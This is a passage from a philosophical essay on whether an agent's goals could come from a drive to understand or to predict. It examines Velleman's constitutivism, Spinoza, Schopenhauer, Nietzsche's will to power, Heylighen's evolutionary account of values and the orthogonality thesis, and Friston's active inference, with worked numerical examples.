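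But a student with the same liking for biology and an equally strong drive to understand what she is doing might come to think of herself as a future science teacher, and the drive would have supported that goal just as strongly. A parent's remark or a fondness for laboratories may explain the difference between the two students. The drive also can't determine which of two opposite goals a person adopts, since a manager who takes a bribe to lose understands what he is doing as well as an honest manager does.

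In his reply to Clark, Velleman says that a rational agent doesn't simply do as many intelligible things as possible, because the agent must also have a motive for each action. He calls the drive to understand what one is doing a "second-order" motive. It affects how people act on their other motives, so it would have nothing to guide in an agent that had no others.

Velleman holds that something is funny if it makes sense to laugh at it and admirable if it makes sense to admire it. If so, intelligibility helps to settle what is worth wanting as well as what to do, which would give the drive more influence. Justin D'Arms, writing in the same symposium as Clark, describes a man who laughs at a story an attractive woman tells him on a date. The laughter makes complete sense in the circumstances, but when he retells the story the next day, he sees that it wasn't funny, even by his own standards.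 Velleman grants that the case appears to refute his view, and considers discounting the effects of things like drink, excitement and other people's laughter. But then he needs a way to tell which influences to discount, and it can't just be whether the laughter makes sense.

### Does every agent have the drive?

Step 2 depends on Velleman's theory being the best explanation of self-knowledge, so it is vulnerable to rival explanations. Kieran Setiya agrees that people who act intentionally have beliefs about what they are doing, but he thinks that an intention is a belief that can move us by itself. If so, the student doesn't need an extra desire to turn her expectations into action. Followers of Hume can't easily accept this, since they deny that beliefs motivate alone, but they can offer a simpler explanation. A man who wants coffee decides to fetch some, and he knows what he is doing because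 he knows what he has decided. They would still have to explain how he knows his decision, so Velleman's theory isn't clearly worse than theirs, but it isn't clearly the best explanation either.

Clark objects to a different part of the argument. He accepts for the sake of argument that every action involves an aim of understanding, but denies that this shows all agents share a motive. Anyone who searches for their keys wants to find their keys, and anyone who searches for a dog wants to find the dog, but it doesn't follow that all searchers share a general desire to find things. (Anscombe accused Aristotle of the same mistake about final ends.) Clark imagines making shrimp Alfredo while sighing without noticing it. He aims to understand his cooking but has no aim concerning his sighs. Velleman's analysis doesn't rule out that an agent has a separate aim of understanding for each action and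 no general drive to understand.

Velleman replies that the aim can't be specific to cooking, because the cook had it before he decided to cook, when he was asking himself whether cooking or something else made more sense. The aim is therefore general and conditional: to do something only if he would understand doing it. Searching is different, since a person may have no aim of finding their keys until they start to look. This is a good reply, though Clark could still say that each choice brings its own aim, which covers only the options in that choice. But a single standing drive seems a simpler explanation than a new aim for every choice.

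Velleman also appeals to social psychology. In experiments, people induced to say something they don't believe often come to believe it, and people led to attribute an emotion to themselves tend to act it out. These findings suggest that human beings like to behave consistently with their picture of themselves, but they don't show that every possible agent must. Clark suggests that Velleman could settle for the weaker but still interesting claim that human beings can't help wanting to understand themselves.

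The parallel with belief, on which Velleman modelled his theory of action, has weakened too. Singh points out in *What's in an Aim?* that Velleman has abandoned his original account of how belief aims at truth, because of a dilemma that Nishi Shah raised. If a disposition to track the truth controls our beliefs strongly, it is hard to see how wishful thinking ever succeeds. If it controls them only weakly, it is hard to see why only evidence seems relevant when we ask ourselves what to believe. This doesn't refute the theory of action itself.

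Even on Velleman's account, goals can exist without the drive. Someone whose hand shoots out to save the glass has a goal before they know anything about it, and a cat stalking a bird presumably does too. Velleman restricts his claim to full-blooded action, which is reasonable if he wants to understand human agency at its fullest. But then the drive can't be what makes goals possible. At most, it turns some creatures that already have goals into more reflective agents.

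### Does it give anyone a reason?

Even if every agent has the drive, step 5 relies on a principle that Katsafanas calls Success: if you aim at something, it becomes a standard for what you do and gives you reasons to act. A chess player who aims at checkmate, for example, has a reason to make the moves that lead there. The principle seems less plausible for a terrorist who aims to kill civilians, because many philosophers deny that his aim gives him any reason to plant a bomb. They may say that rationality requires him either to take the means to his aim or to give it up.

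Singh argues against Velleman that if an aim is part of being an agent, that explains why its standard of success applies to all agents, but not why the standard has authority over any of them. "Success" may mean only that someone got what they were aiming at, which leaves open whether they ought to have aimed at it. Constitutivists can add the principle that people ought to pursue their aims, but then they have assumed some authority from the start. This objection seems logically right to me, though it damages only the more ambitious versions of the theory. Someone who already accepts that aims give reasons can still learn something from the discovery that all agents share an aim.

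Another objection is that every action would be good just by being an action. *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds* attributes a version of this objection to Clark: if nothing is an action without autonomy, and autonomy is also the aim of action, then every action achieves its aim. Behaviour without autonomy would not be an action at all, just as a metal with atomic number 82 is a different element rather than defective gold. Velleman answers that self-understanding comes in degrees, so an action can aim at self-understanding and achieve little of it.

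That answer leads to a problem that Katsafanas considers severe. The original argument showed at most that agents want some knowledge of what they are doing, but to rank actions, Velleman needs them to want as much of it as possible. People who want to know about quantum physics are often content with a popular book, and someone could be equally content with a rough idea of himself. I can't see how knowing that I am walking to my office would commit me to finding out why I chose my career.

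The ranking also gives odd results for a man who values writing a novel far more than comfort, but who is lazy and knows it. Given his character, lying on the sofa makes more sense than a sudden burst of work. So if the better reason is whatever makes an action more intelligible, he seems to have most reason to stay there. Even someone who thinks all reasons depend on what people want could object, since the man is neglecting what he wants most. Velleman replies that the man is hard to understand while he is so divided, and would make more sense if he got rid of his laziness. The philosopher Michael Bukoski answers that this doesn't help the man now. Reforming himself would also take effort, which may not make sense for someone so lazy, and he could become just as intelligible by giving up the novel.

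### Could an agent opt out?

David Enoch's "shmagency" objection applies to any theory that derives reasons from what agency is. Katsafanas introduces it with two people who move their rooks diagonally. If a spectator complains that this isn't chess, they can agree and say they are playing "shmess", which is like chess except for that rule. Enoch imagines someone who treats action in the same way. If she is told that nothing counts as an action unless it aims at self-understanding, she replies that she is happy to perform "shmactions", which are just like actions but lack that aim. She would need a reason to be an agent rather than a "shmagent", and the theory can't give her one without assuming that its standard already applies to her.

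The usual reply is that agency is inescapable. A person can decline to play chess, but deciding to be a shmagent is itself an action. Katsafanas accepts this reply if "action" just means doing anything intentionally, because then an intentional shmaction is a contradiction. But on Velleman's account, acting also involves aiming to understand oneself. If someone can do things intentionally without that aim, she can escape the aim while still acting intentionally. The reply therefore works only if intentional action requires the drive to understand oneself, and step 2 didn't establish that beyond doubt.

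Enoch also denies that inescapability would help, because being unable to avoid doing something doesn't mean you should do it. Katsafanas answers that the theory is about what people inescapably *aim* at. A person can succeed or fail at stumbling on the pavement only if they are trying to stumble, perhaps for a play. On his view, an alcoholic with an inescapable craving does have some reason to drink, but the alcoholic's other aims may outweigh it. Having an aim gives a person a reason, on this account, and if the aim is inescapable, everyone has that reason. The account therefore depends entirely on the principle that aims give reasons, which Enoch and Singh are free to reject.

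Velleman's bolder reply is that the aim is self-validating. Suppose an agent wonders whether to care about self-understanding. If Velleman's theory is true, she will deliberate by asking whether caring or not caring makes more sense for her. Caring about self-understanding helps her make sense of herself, so she will decide to care.

Bukoski argues that some agents would correctly decide against the aim of understanding themselves. A committed utilitarian, for example, believes that only happiness matters, so it makes most sense for her to regard every other standard as arbitrary, including the standard of what makes sense to her. She has deliberated exactly as Velleman says she should, and has concluded that the aim has no authority. She may keep pursuing it because she can't help it, but, much like the unwilling addict, she is moved by something she doesn't endorse. Many philosophers who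 base reasons on motives say that the addict's craving gives him no reason to take the drug. By the same rule, her drive to understand herself would give her no reasons either.

I think this answer succeeds against self-validation. But it assumes that the utilitarian has the drive, so it doesn't show that the drive is absent.

### A principle in place of the drive

Christine Korsgaard avoids relying on a drive. Katsafanas explains that she starts from the idea that an action must come from the agent as a unified whole. Someone who wants both to go for a walk and to keep working can reflect on the two desires, and then needs a principle for choosing between them. Principles such as "act on the strongest desire" and "do the honourable thing" unify him to different degrees. Korsgaard argues that only Kant's Categorical Imperative, which requires us to act on principles that we could will everyone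 to follow, unifies an agent fully. She concludes that this principle governs every action, and that the core of ordinary morality follows from it.

This would constrain goals far more than Velleman's drive does, if it worked. But the wishes to walk and to work exist before the principle is applied to them, so Korsgaard is explaining how agents should choose among desires, not where desires come from. She also faces the problem about degrees. An agent may need some unity to act, but it doesn't follow that he must seek as much as possible. And a single-minded tyrant looks more unified than most decent people, who worry about whether they are doing the right thing.

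For Sharon Street, valuing something involves more than wanting it. A person can want to be fit without caring about exercise, but if she is fully aware that exercise is the only way to get fit and still doesn't value it, she doesn't really value being fit. Street accepts no standard for values beyond this kind of coherence, and she doesn't try to derive anyone's starting values from it. So on her view, if Gibbard's coherent Caligula really did value suffering above everything, he would have good reason to cause it.

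## Do all drives share one underlying aim?

Velleman's drive to understand works on desires that people already have, and many of those desires come from other drives, such as hunger, lust and ambition. Some philosophers hold that all these drives are forms of one deeper drive. If that deeper drive aims at understanding, then goals do come from a drive to think. Baruch Spinoza came close to arguing this.

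### Spinoza on persisting and understanding

Spinoza wrote his *Ethics* (1677) in the style of a geometry textbook, with numbered propositions and proofs. In Part III he argues that everything strives to go on existing:

- Only something outside a thing can destroy it (proposition 4).
- Each thing, as far as it can by its own power, strives to persist in its being (proposition 6).
- This striving, or *conatus*, is the thing's actual essence (proposition 7).
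- The striving has no time limit built into it (proposition 8).
- The human mind strives to persist whether its ideas are clear or confused, and is aware of doing so (proposition 9).

Spinoza uses "appetite" for the striving of mind and body together, and "desire" for appetite that we are aware of. So a thirsty man's desire for water and a lonely man's desire for company are both forms that this striving takes in their circumstances.

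Spinoza's move from proposition 4 to proposition 6 is doubtful. He reasons that a thing can't contain anything that would destroy it, so it is opposed to whatever would. But "opposed" may mean only that the two can't exist together, as a thing can't be both square and round, which doesn't imply that either resists the other. A pebble contains nothing that would destroy it, but it does nothing to stop a hammer from crushing it. Proposition 4 also has apparent exceptions, such as a candle that burns itself out and a person who commits suicide. Spinoza replies that in suicide, outside causes overcome the person's own nature. That may be true of some suicides, but if every wish to die counts as foreign to the person who has it, no suicide could be a counterexample.

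The aim of persisting isn't specifically cognitive, since a tree strives to persist as much as a philosopher does. In Part IV, proposition 26, Spinoza derives an aim of understanding by asking what persisting means for a mind that reasons. He holds that a thing's striving is its essence, so it strives to do whatever follows from its nature. Reason is the mind in so far as it understands things clearly, so when we strive from reason, we strive to understand. A reasoning mind therefore counts as useful only what helps it to understand. Spinoza had just argued that nobody strives to persist for the sake of something else, so he takes understanding to be a final goal.

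Proposition 26 applies to people only "in so far as" they reason. A baker, in so far as she bakes, is trying to make bread, but it doesn't follow that her love for her children comes from a drive to make bread. Spinoza knew this, writing in a passage from the end of Part IV, which Hall of People's *Baruch Spinoza* reproduces, that our understanding defines only a part of us, although "the best part". He also thought that a wise person enjoys good food, music and the theatre in moderation, because they keep the body fit and the mind able to understand more. Although a wise person may see food that way, a hungry child doesn't want it because of a drive to understand.

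Keeping what one has is also different from getting more. A mind that understands the first book of Euclid could persist in understanding it by going over the proofs every morning, without learning anything new. Spinoza can answer that a mind that understands more has more power, so outside causes are less likely to overwhelm it. But that seems to turn learning back into a means of persisting.

The striving also does not determine what a creature wants. Spinoza himself remarks that a horse and a man both feel lust, but that their lusts differ because their natures differ.

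### Schopenhauer on will and intellect

Arthur Schopenhauer believed that wanting comes first and thinking serves it. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), he argued that everything in nature is fundamentally "will", and that animals have intellects, like claws or wings, to help them get what they want. In a second volume (1844), he supported this with several observations. He noted that a newborn baby wants things furiously before it understands anything, and that wanting, unlike thinking, doesn't tire us. He also claimed that people who add up their own accounts, even honest people, make more mistakes in their own favour than against themselves.

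The baby is the best of these examples, and makes it hard to believe that all wanting depends on a drive to understand. But the baby may have several drives, for milk, warmth and company. Schopenhauer argues for a single will by analogy. Each of us knows one object from the inside, our own body, and finds will there. He supposes that we would find will in everything else if we could know it from the inside too, but one case is very little evidence for a claim about everything.

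Even if Schopenhauer is right about the single will, it doesn't give anyone goals. He thought that people can always say why they want a particular thing, but not why they want anything at all, because willing as a whole has no purpose. His will is rather like a bare drive to optimise, but he never expected to derive a goal from it.

Schopenhauer recommended that we stop willing altogether, as Katsafanas describes in *Fugitive Pleasure and the Meaningful Life* (2015). He thought that wanting something hurts until we get it, that getting it only ends the hurt, and that another want soon follows. It is hard to see how an intellect that exists to serve the will could bring the will to a stop, and Schopenhauer treats this as a rare exception. If anyone has managed it, understanding ended their goals without giving them new ones.

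### Nietzsche on overcoming resistance

Nietzsche agreed that wanting is more basic than thinking, but denied that people most want their wants to stop. He also rejected Spinoza's law of self-preservation, writing in a notebook that every living thing does all it can "not to preserve itself but to become more". He called this tendency the "will to power". On Katsafanas's reading, which follows the philosopher Bernard Reginster, willing power means wanting to meet and overcome resistance while pursuing some other goal, rather than wanting to rule over others.

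The argument for this rests on what a drive is. As Katsafanas explains in *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* (2013), a drive doesn't just wait for a stimulus. It affects how people see and feel about things, so that they look for opportunities to act on it. Some scholars think that Nietzsche's drives are little agents inside a person, but Katsafanas objects that this would explain agency by assuming it. His own argument goes roughly as follows:

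1. Because a drive aims at an activity, such as eating, no object satisfies it for good, and a person acting on it keeps looking for new objects.
2. New objects bring new resistance.
3. So a person acting on a drive is also looking for resistance to overcome.
4. All human action springs from drives.
5. So every human action aims at overcoming resistance, whatever else it aims at.

If the argument works, overcoming resistance is a constitutive aim of action, as self-understanding is for Velleman. Katsafanas gives the example of his own writing. He aims to finish a chapter, but also to meet difficulties along the way.

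Suppose a woman buys a newspaper for its crossword. Her drive aims at solving puzzles, and today's crossword is its object. If she only wanted a correctly filled grid, she could copy the answers from the back page, but she doesn't look at them. When she finishes in five minutes, she is disappointed and buys a harder puzzle. She wouldn't buy one in Finnish, which she can't read, because she wants resistance that she has some chance of overcoming. She seems to want the difficulty as well as the solution.

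Suppose a man in the same shop buys a sandwich. He meets a little resistance too, since he has to unwrap the sandwich and chew it. But he would be just as happy if somebody had unwrapped it for him, and he won't look for a tougher one tomorrow. Resistance comes with his eating, but he isn't aiming at it, so step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. *Normativity and the Will to Power* similarly points out that every action uses up energy, but that this doesn't make using up energy the aim of every action. To show that someone aims at resistance, we need evidence that they would choose it over the same result without it, and we have that evidence only for the crossword solver.

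Rest is an even harder case for the view that all drives aim at resistance. Someone who lies down for a nap wants quiet and a soft pillow. In *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013), Katsafanas discusses similar cases, such as watching a sitcom, and replies that they do involve slight resistance, because the viewer has to pay attention. But viewers don't try to increase that resistance, for example by turning the sound down. He also argues that a small action, such as moving a pen, can be part of a larger one that does aim at resistance. A nap might be part of a hard week's work in this way, but a retired man may nap with no further project in mind.

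Avoidance raises a different problem. Someone who crosses the road to get away from a barking dog wants less resistance. If the dog counts as an obstacle to her safety that she overcomes by crossing, then "overcoming resistance" means little more than doing what one set out to do, and every action aims at that.

Nietzsche's "last men", in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, live for easy pleasures. They avoid exertion, work only because it entertains them, and make up their quarrels quickly to protect their digestion. They seem quite content, and when Zarathustra describes them to a crowd, the crowd begs to become like them. Katsafanas argues that such people frustrate their deepest aim, and that their contentment can't last because the wish for resistance soon returns. We could test this by seeing whether comfortable people grow restless and look for something difficult to do. Many do, and there is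 some evidence that people are most satisfied by tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for them. But this shows only that people often want a challenge, whereas the theory is that they want one in everything they do. It is simpler to suppose that the crossword solver wants difficulty and the man having a nap doesn't.

Even if every action aimed at overcoming resistance, a surgeon who likes difficult operations and a burglar who likes difficult locks would both achieve that aim. Katsafanas grants that resistance isn't attractive by itself, since a person could get plenty of it by repeatedly slamming a hand in a car door. He thinks people need demanding values, such as justice or the warrior's code in Homer, before a struggle seems worthwhile. He also argues that we should reject values that conflict with the aim of overcoming resistance. That would count against a life devoted to comfort,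 but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to choose surgery over burglary.

The aim of overcoming resistance isn't a cognitive one, since people can pursue it by wrestling as well as by solving a problem. Nietzsche thought that philosophers' drives shape their theories, because each drive tries to present its own aim as the purpose of existence. If he was right, thinking serves the drives much as Schopenhauer supposed.

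Scholars disagree about whether any of this is what Nietzsche meant. *The Will to Power as Naturalist Critical Ontology* presents the will to power as a description of how all events unfold, and denies that it is a theory of drives or a tendency to overcome resistance. On that reading, the argument is more Katsafanas's than Nietzsche's, though this doesn't affect its merit.

### Staying alive as the source of values

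Biology explains better than Spinoza did why some things strive to persist and pebbles don't. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) starts from "autopoiesis", Greek for self-production. A living thing needs food and energy to constantly rebuild its own parts, and it dies if this process stops. Some things are therefore good for it and others bad. Even a bacterium changes direction when it senses less food or more poison.

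Heylighen takes up the psychologist Donald Campbell's idea that organisms have "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the berry can kill it. Pain, fear and curiosity work in a similar way, as do beliefs and social norms in people. People can also imagine several possible futures and choose one as a goal.

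This may well explain where drives come from, but it doesn't show that they share an aim. People like sweet things because sugar helped keep their ancestors alive, yet someone who puts artificial sweetener in her tea wants the sweetness without the calories. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die, which helps them reproduce but not persist. Heylighen groups survival, growth and reproduction together as "fitness", and he insists that the selectors don't combine their results into a single score. Fitness is therefore the common cause of the drives rather than something that every drive aims at. He derives drives from selection, so creatures have the drives they do, including curiosity, because creatures with less useful drives died out.

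Heylighen also argues that no intelligence could work without built-in values, and that the orthogonality thesis is therefore wrong about real minds. He begins with how quickly possibilities multiply. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, the number of possible sequences is

30<sup>60</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000<sup>500</sup>, or 10<sup>2000</sup>, possible answers of 500 words to a question. Outside games and texts there is no limit at all to what might happen next. No computer could examine all these possibilities one by one, a difficulty that Heylighen calls the "frame problem". An intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly everything from the start. To do that it needs a sense of what is relevant, and he thinks that values provide it.

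He thinks a single goal such as making paperclips wouldn't be enough. The agent would have to consider everything that might get in its way, including rust, termites and sunspots. It would also have to work out how the remedies affect each other, since replacing wood with metal to stop termites makes rust more likely.

Heylighen is surely right that an agent has to be selective. But what is relevant depends on the goal, and a sense of relevance acquired for one goal can serve another. The bribed football manager learned what matters in a match by trying to win, and now uses that knowledge to lose. Like an honest manager, he pays attention to the injured defender and ignores the colour of the referee's socks. The orthogonality thesis doesn't require an agent with no values, and the frame problem shows only that an agent needs some way of judging what matters.

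Heylighen could reply that football is a limited setting with fixed rules, and that in the wider world only a rich mixture of values can guide an agent from one moment to the next. That may be true, but the mixture could still be very unlike our own values. And people working for Yudkowsky's paperclip-buying aliens could use everything they know about the world in their work without caring about paperclips.

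His discussion of large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text will continue, also separates intelligence from staying alive. He says that these programs don't maintain themselves and have no values of their own, but can still pick out what is relevant because they have acquired preferences from human writing and people's feedback. So on his account, an intelligence can get its values from others. He also warns that programs able to copy themselves might evolve values that conflict with human ones. If those programs were as intelligent as today's models, equally intelligent programs would have different goals.

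A program that developed lasting goals without maintaining itself or picking the goals up from anyone would be evidence against Heylighen's account of where values come from. Researchers could test his frame-problem argument by giving a capable agent a series of strange new goals without changing its knowledge. The results would support him if the agent handled unfamiliar situations well with goals like ours but badly with strange ones. If it pursued the strange goals just as skilfully, his case against the orthogonality thesis would fail, even though the agent still had to decide what to ignore.

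## Can wanting be reduced to predicting?

Heylighen thinks values guide a living thing towards what it needs to keep itself going. The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from the same needs, but he thinks we can explain how living things meet them without mentioning values or desires. According to active inference, the theory he developed with colleagues, a thirsty woman walks to the tap because her brain predicts that she will soon be drinking, and she acts to make the prediction come true. Wanting water would then be a way of predicting it. If that is right, Hume was wrong to think that desires differ in kind from beliefs, and a drive to predict might lie behind everything we want.

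### Surprise and free energy

People can live only within narrow limits. Their temperature has to stay near 37°C, and they need fairly steady levels of sugar and water in their blood. Friston's free energy principle holds that anything that keeps itself within such limits behaves as if it were predicting what it will sense and keeping its "surprise" low. Surprise in this sense is a number rather than a feeling:

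surprise = −ln P(o)

Here o is an observation, P(o) is its probability according to the agent's model of the world, and ln is the natural logarithm. An observation with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1/100 has a surprise of 4.61.

An agent usually can't work out P(o), because it would have to consider every hidden state of the world that might have produced the observation. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, answers that it can work out a different quantity, the variational free energy:

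F = Σ Q(x) × ln [Q(x) / P(o, x)]

Each x is a possible hidden state, Q(x) is the probability the agent currently gives it, and P(o, x) is the probability of that state and the observation o together, according to the agent's model. F is never lower than the surprise, so keeping F low also keeps the surprise low.

Suppose a woman in bed hears drumming on the roof. She had thought there was a 20% chance of rain. Rain causes drumming nine times in ten, and squirrels cause it on one dry night in ten, so the probability of drumming was 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and its surprise is 1.35. If she ignores the noise and still puts rain at 20%, her free energy is 1.86. If she raises her estimate to 69%, as Bayes's rule for learning from evidence requires, her free energy falls to 1.35. No other estimate would lower it further, but she could still lower it by putting in earplugs, because silence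 had a probability of 0.74 and so a surprise of only 0.30.

An agent can therefore reduce free energy by updating its beliefs to match the world, as in perception, or by acting to make the world match them. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, describe both as serving a single objective.

### How a prediction becomes an action

On this theory, the brain raises an arm by predicting the sensations of an arm that is already up. These don't match the sensations from the actual arm, which is still down. The brain could resolve the mismatch by dropping the prediction, but instead it gives the prediction high "precision", meaning a lot of weight relative to the incoming evidence. Reflexes then contract the muscles until the arm is where the brain predicted. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), describe the same explanation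 for a hungry rat. The rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry.

Where Velleman relied on a desire to know what one is doing to turn expectations into actions, active inference relies on precision.

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, think that explaining behaviour by predictions improves on the usual explanation, that people do whatever has most value for them. They object that "value" often means only whatever a person's behaviour maximises, which makes the explanation circular. They replace values with prior beliefs about the states that the agent will occupy, and show that suitable prior beliefs can produce any optimal course of action. Their objection is fair when our only evidence of what someone values is what she does. But it applies equally to prior beliefs if our only evidence that a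 woman expects to drink is that she then drinks.

### Replacing desires with prior preferences

In *Active inference and epistemic value* (2015), Friston, Rigoli and colleagues extended the theory to planning. Their agent considers several plans, or "policies", works out the expected free energy of each and chooses the policy with the lowest. In the form used by Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, it is the negative of two sums:

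G(π) = − Σ Q(o | π) × ln P(o) − Σ Q(o | π) × D(o)

- π is a policy, and G(π) is its expected free energy.
- o is something the agent might observe, and each sum covers all the possibilities.
- Q(o | π) is the probability that the agent gives to observing o if it follows π.
- P(o) is the agent's prior preference for o. Prior preferences add up to 1, as probabilities do, and are higher for the outcomes that the agent favours.
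- D(o) is how far observing o would shift the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world. It equals Σ Q(x | o) × ln [Q(x | o) / Q(x | π)], where Q(x | π) is the agent's belief before the observation and Q(x | o) is its belief afterwards.

The first sum is the expected log prior preference, and the second is the expected information gain. Because of the minus signs, the policy with the lowest G has the highest total of the two sums, so we can treat that total as the policy's score.

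Suppose a traveller has to choose between two paths and knows both so well that neither can teach him anything. The information gain is then zero on both. His prior preference is 0.9 for finding water and 0.1 for finding none. One path yields water half the time, so it scores

0.5 × ln 0.9 + 0.5 × ln 0.1 = −1.20.

The other yields water nine times in ten, so it scores

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33.

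The second score is higher, and he takes the second path. If we swap his preferences, so that he has 0.1 for water and 0.9 for none, the second path scores

0.9 × ln 0.1 + 0.1 × ln 0.9 = −2.08

and loses to the first, which still scores −1.20. The traveller makes the same forecasts and uses the same formula in both cases. His goal was in the prior preference.

We can redescribe the two football managers in the same way. To turn a utility function into prior preferences, we take e<sup>U</sup> for each outcome and divide by the total. The honest manager's prior preferences for a win, a draw and a loss are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the bribed manager's are about 0.04, 0.26 and 0.71. If they have nothing to learn, each will make the same substitution as before. Friston and colleagues equate the first sum with expected utility. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022)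 presents expected free energy as a fairly universal objective that shares terms with several other accounts of optimal behaviour. An objective that suits nearly any agent can't favour one agent's goals over another's.

The second sum matters when there is something to learn. Suppose a third path leads to water six times in ten, which gives it −0.98 on the first sum. It also passes a lookout from which the traveller can see whether anyone lives in the next valley. He thinks the odds are even and doesn't mind which is true. Finding out adds ln 2, or 0.69, so the path scores −0.29 in total and narrowly beats the best of the others. He accepts a greater risk of thirst to satisfy his curiosity. If he were also indifferent between water and no water, the first sum would be the same for every path, and he would go wherever he could learn most, like some artificial agents that researchers have built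 to seek knowledge.

### The dark room problem

If brains work to avoid surprise, it seems that people should shut themselves in a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected ever happens. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed this "dark room problem" in 2012 in the form of a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. (The philosopher is Andy Clark, not the Clark who criticised Velleman.)

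The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) points out that evolution and experience give agents prior beliefs, and that most agents would be very surprised to be shut in a dark room. A person expects to be fed, so going hungry in the dark would surprise her. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that a bat might well expect to spend long periods in the dark.

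The reply does explain why people avoid dark rooms, but only because their prior beliefs don't adjust to whatever room they are in. Suppose the traveller has no fixed preferences, and P(o) is his forecast for each path. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) shows that expected free energy is then the unpredictability of his future observations minus the information gain. Each path's score is the negative of this quantity. With nothing to learn, a path that yields water half the time scores −0.69, and one that yields it nine times in ten scores −0.33. A path that certainly has no water scores 0, the highest score possible. Information gain can't raise a score above 0, because on average an observation can't teach him more than its own unpredictability, so exploring can at best tie with the waterless path. If his prior preference for water stays at 0.9 whatever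 he forecasts, the waterless path scores −2.30 and he avoids it. Good forecasting alone therefore wouldn't keep him from dying of thirst. He also needs an expectation of water that doesn't depend on his forecasts.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) reply instead in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimises prediction error over the long term will be curious and so leave the room to explore. This is true of the traveller who is indifferent to water, since his preferences are fixed too. But if an agent wants only accurate predictions, it can already make perfect ones over the long term in a room where nothing ever happens.

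Sun and Firestone (2020) think the problem goes beyond food and exploration. People also dance, ride rollercoasters, give to charity and read poetry, and sometimes they seek out surprise for the thrill. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), answer that some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while other predictions gain it through habit or learning from parents and friends. On this account, a woman might give to charity because her parents did and she has come to expect it of herself.

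That could be true of some donors. But if people sat in dark rooms all day, we could explain that by saying they had learned to expect it. The account explains a donor's giving only if we have evidence of her prediction apart from the giving itself. Seth and his co-authors accept something like this about the free energy principle as a whole. They think its value lies in the testable hypotheses it leads to, rather than in attempts to prove or refute it.

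### Klein against Clark

Colin Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that attempts to solve the dark room problem with predictions alone either conflict with the evidence or require an impossible amount of computation. His later chapter, *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), builds on David Lewis's view that any values can go with any beliefs. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), explain the challenge with a case about contaminated water, which goes roughly as follows:

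1. If the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" is to make a man drink, it has to resist evidence. Otherwise, after a long thirsty day, he might just conclude that he is someone who doesn't drink when he is thirsty.
2. If he learns that the water is contaminated, he has to stop making the prediction.
3. So the prediction must resist some evidence and yield to other evidence, which means it needs a built-in exception for contaminated water.
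4. He would need similar exceptions for every situation he might meet, and nobody's beliefs are that complicated.

Hume's followers have a simpler explanation. The man believes that the water is contaminated, and so he no longer wants it.

According to Junker and colleagues, Andy Clark replies that a desire is a prediction of what we would observe if we acted in a certain way. Desires and beliefs are all predictions, but they differ in precision and in the periods of time they cover. Clark could say that the man needs no list of exceptions. On this account, the man still predicts with high precision that he will stay healthy and get enough to drink, and what he knows about contamination lowers the precision of his prediction that he will drink from this well.

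This seems a good answer to the complaint about exceptions, since people do work out what to do from a few general aims. But something other than the evidence must give the prediction of health its high precision, because a sick man with every reason to expect to stay sick can still want to get well. If the brain gives it high precision because health would be good for him, then the brain already ranks outcomes as better and worse, and Clark hoped to replace that ranking. Junker and colleagues worry that desire would then return "through the back door".

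Klein also doubts that predictions make the theory simpler overall. In a note to the 2018 paper, he compares the theory to a universal Turing machine, an extremely simple computer that can run any program but needs very complicated input. His letter *Predictive Processing* (2020) adds a worry about speed. Many versions of the theory hold that each level of the brain passes only its errors up to the next. If the error signal is just "wrong", the brain has to keep guessing, which is no use when a lion is coming. If the signal gives the full difference between the brain's guess and the lion, the brain could have sent a description of the lion instead. Klein accepts that error signals work well for some tasks, such as controlling movement. His worry counts against a particular account of how brains work, and Clark's view of desire could still be right if brains send their signals some other way.

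### Can one state be both a belief and a desire?

Yon and colleagues object that the theory treats beliefs and desires as the same thing. They quote Friston, Clark and Van de Cruys as saying that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Suppose a woman reaches for a mug. If a single state represents both where her hand is and where she wants it, that state has to represent her hand as already on the mug while it is still by her side. Friston's answer is that her brain gives less weight to the sensations from her arm until the hand arrives. But if something knocks her arm off course, she can notice and correct it before she reaches the mug. Yon and colleagues point out that, in these models, giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, so a prediction that works as a desire can't also work as a belief that responds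 to evidence. They accept that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, but deny that this could be true of all levels.

They also appeal to addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Some people with an addiction expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases are less damaging to Friston's view than they look, because he can distinguish the prediction "I will take the drug" from "I will enjoy it", and he identifies wanting only with the first.

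A harder case is someone who wants what she firmly expects not to get. A prisoner with ten years left to serve wants to go home tonight. If wanting is predicting, she predicts both that she will be home tonight and that she won't. But she has no doubt about where she will sleep, and she could tell us at once which of the two she believes, even if we say that her brain makes the two predictions at different levels.

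### Two theories under one name

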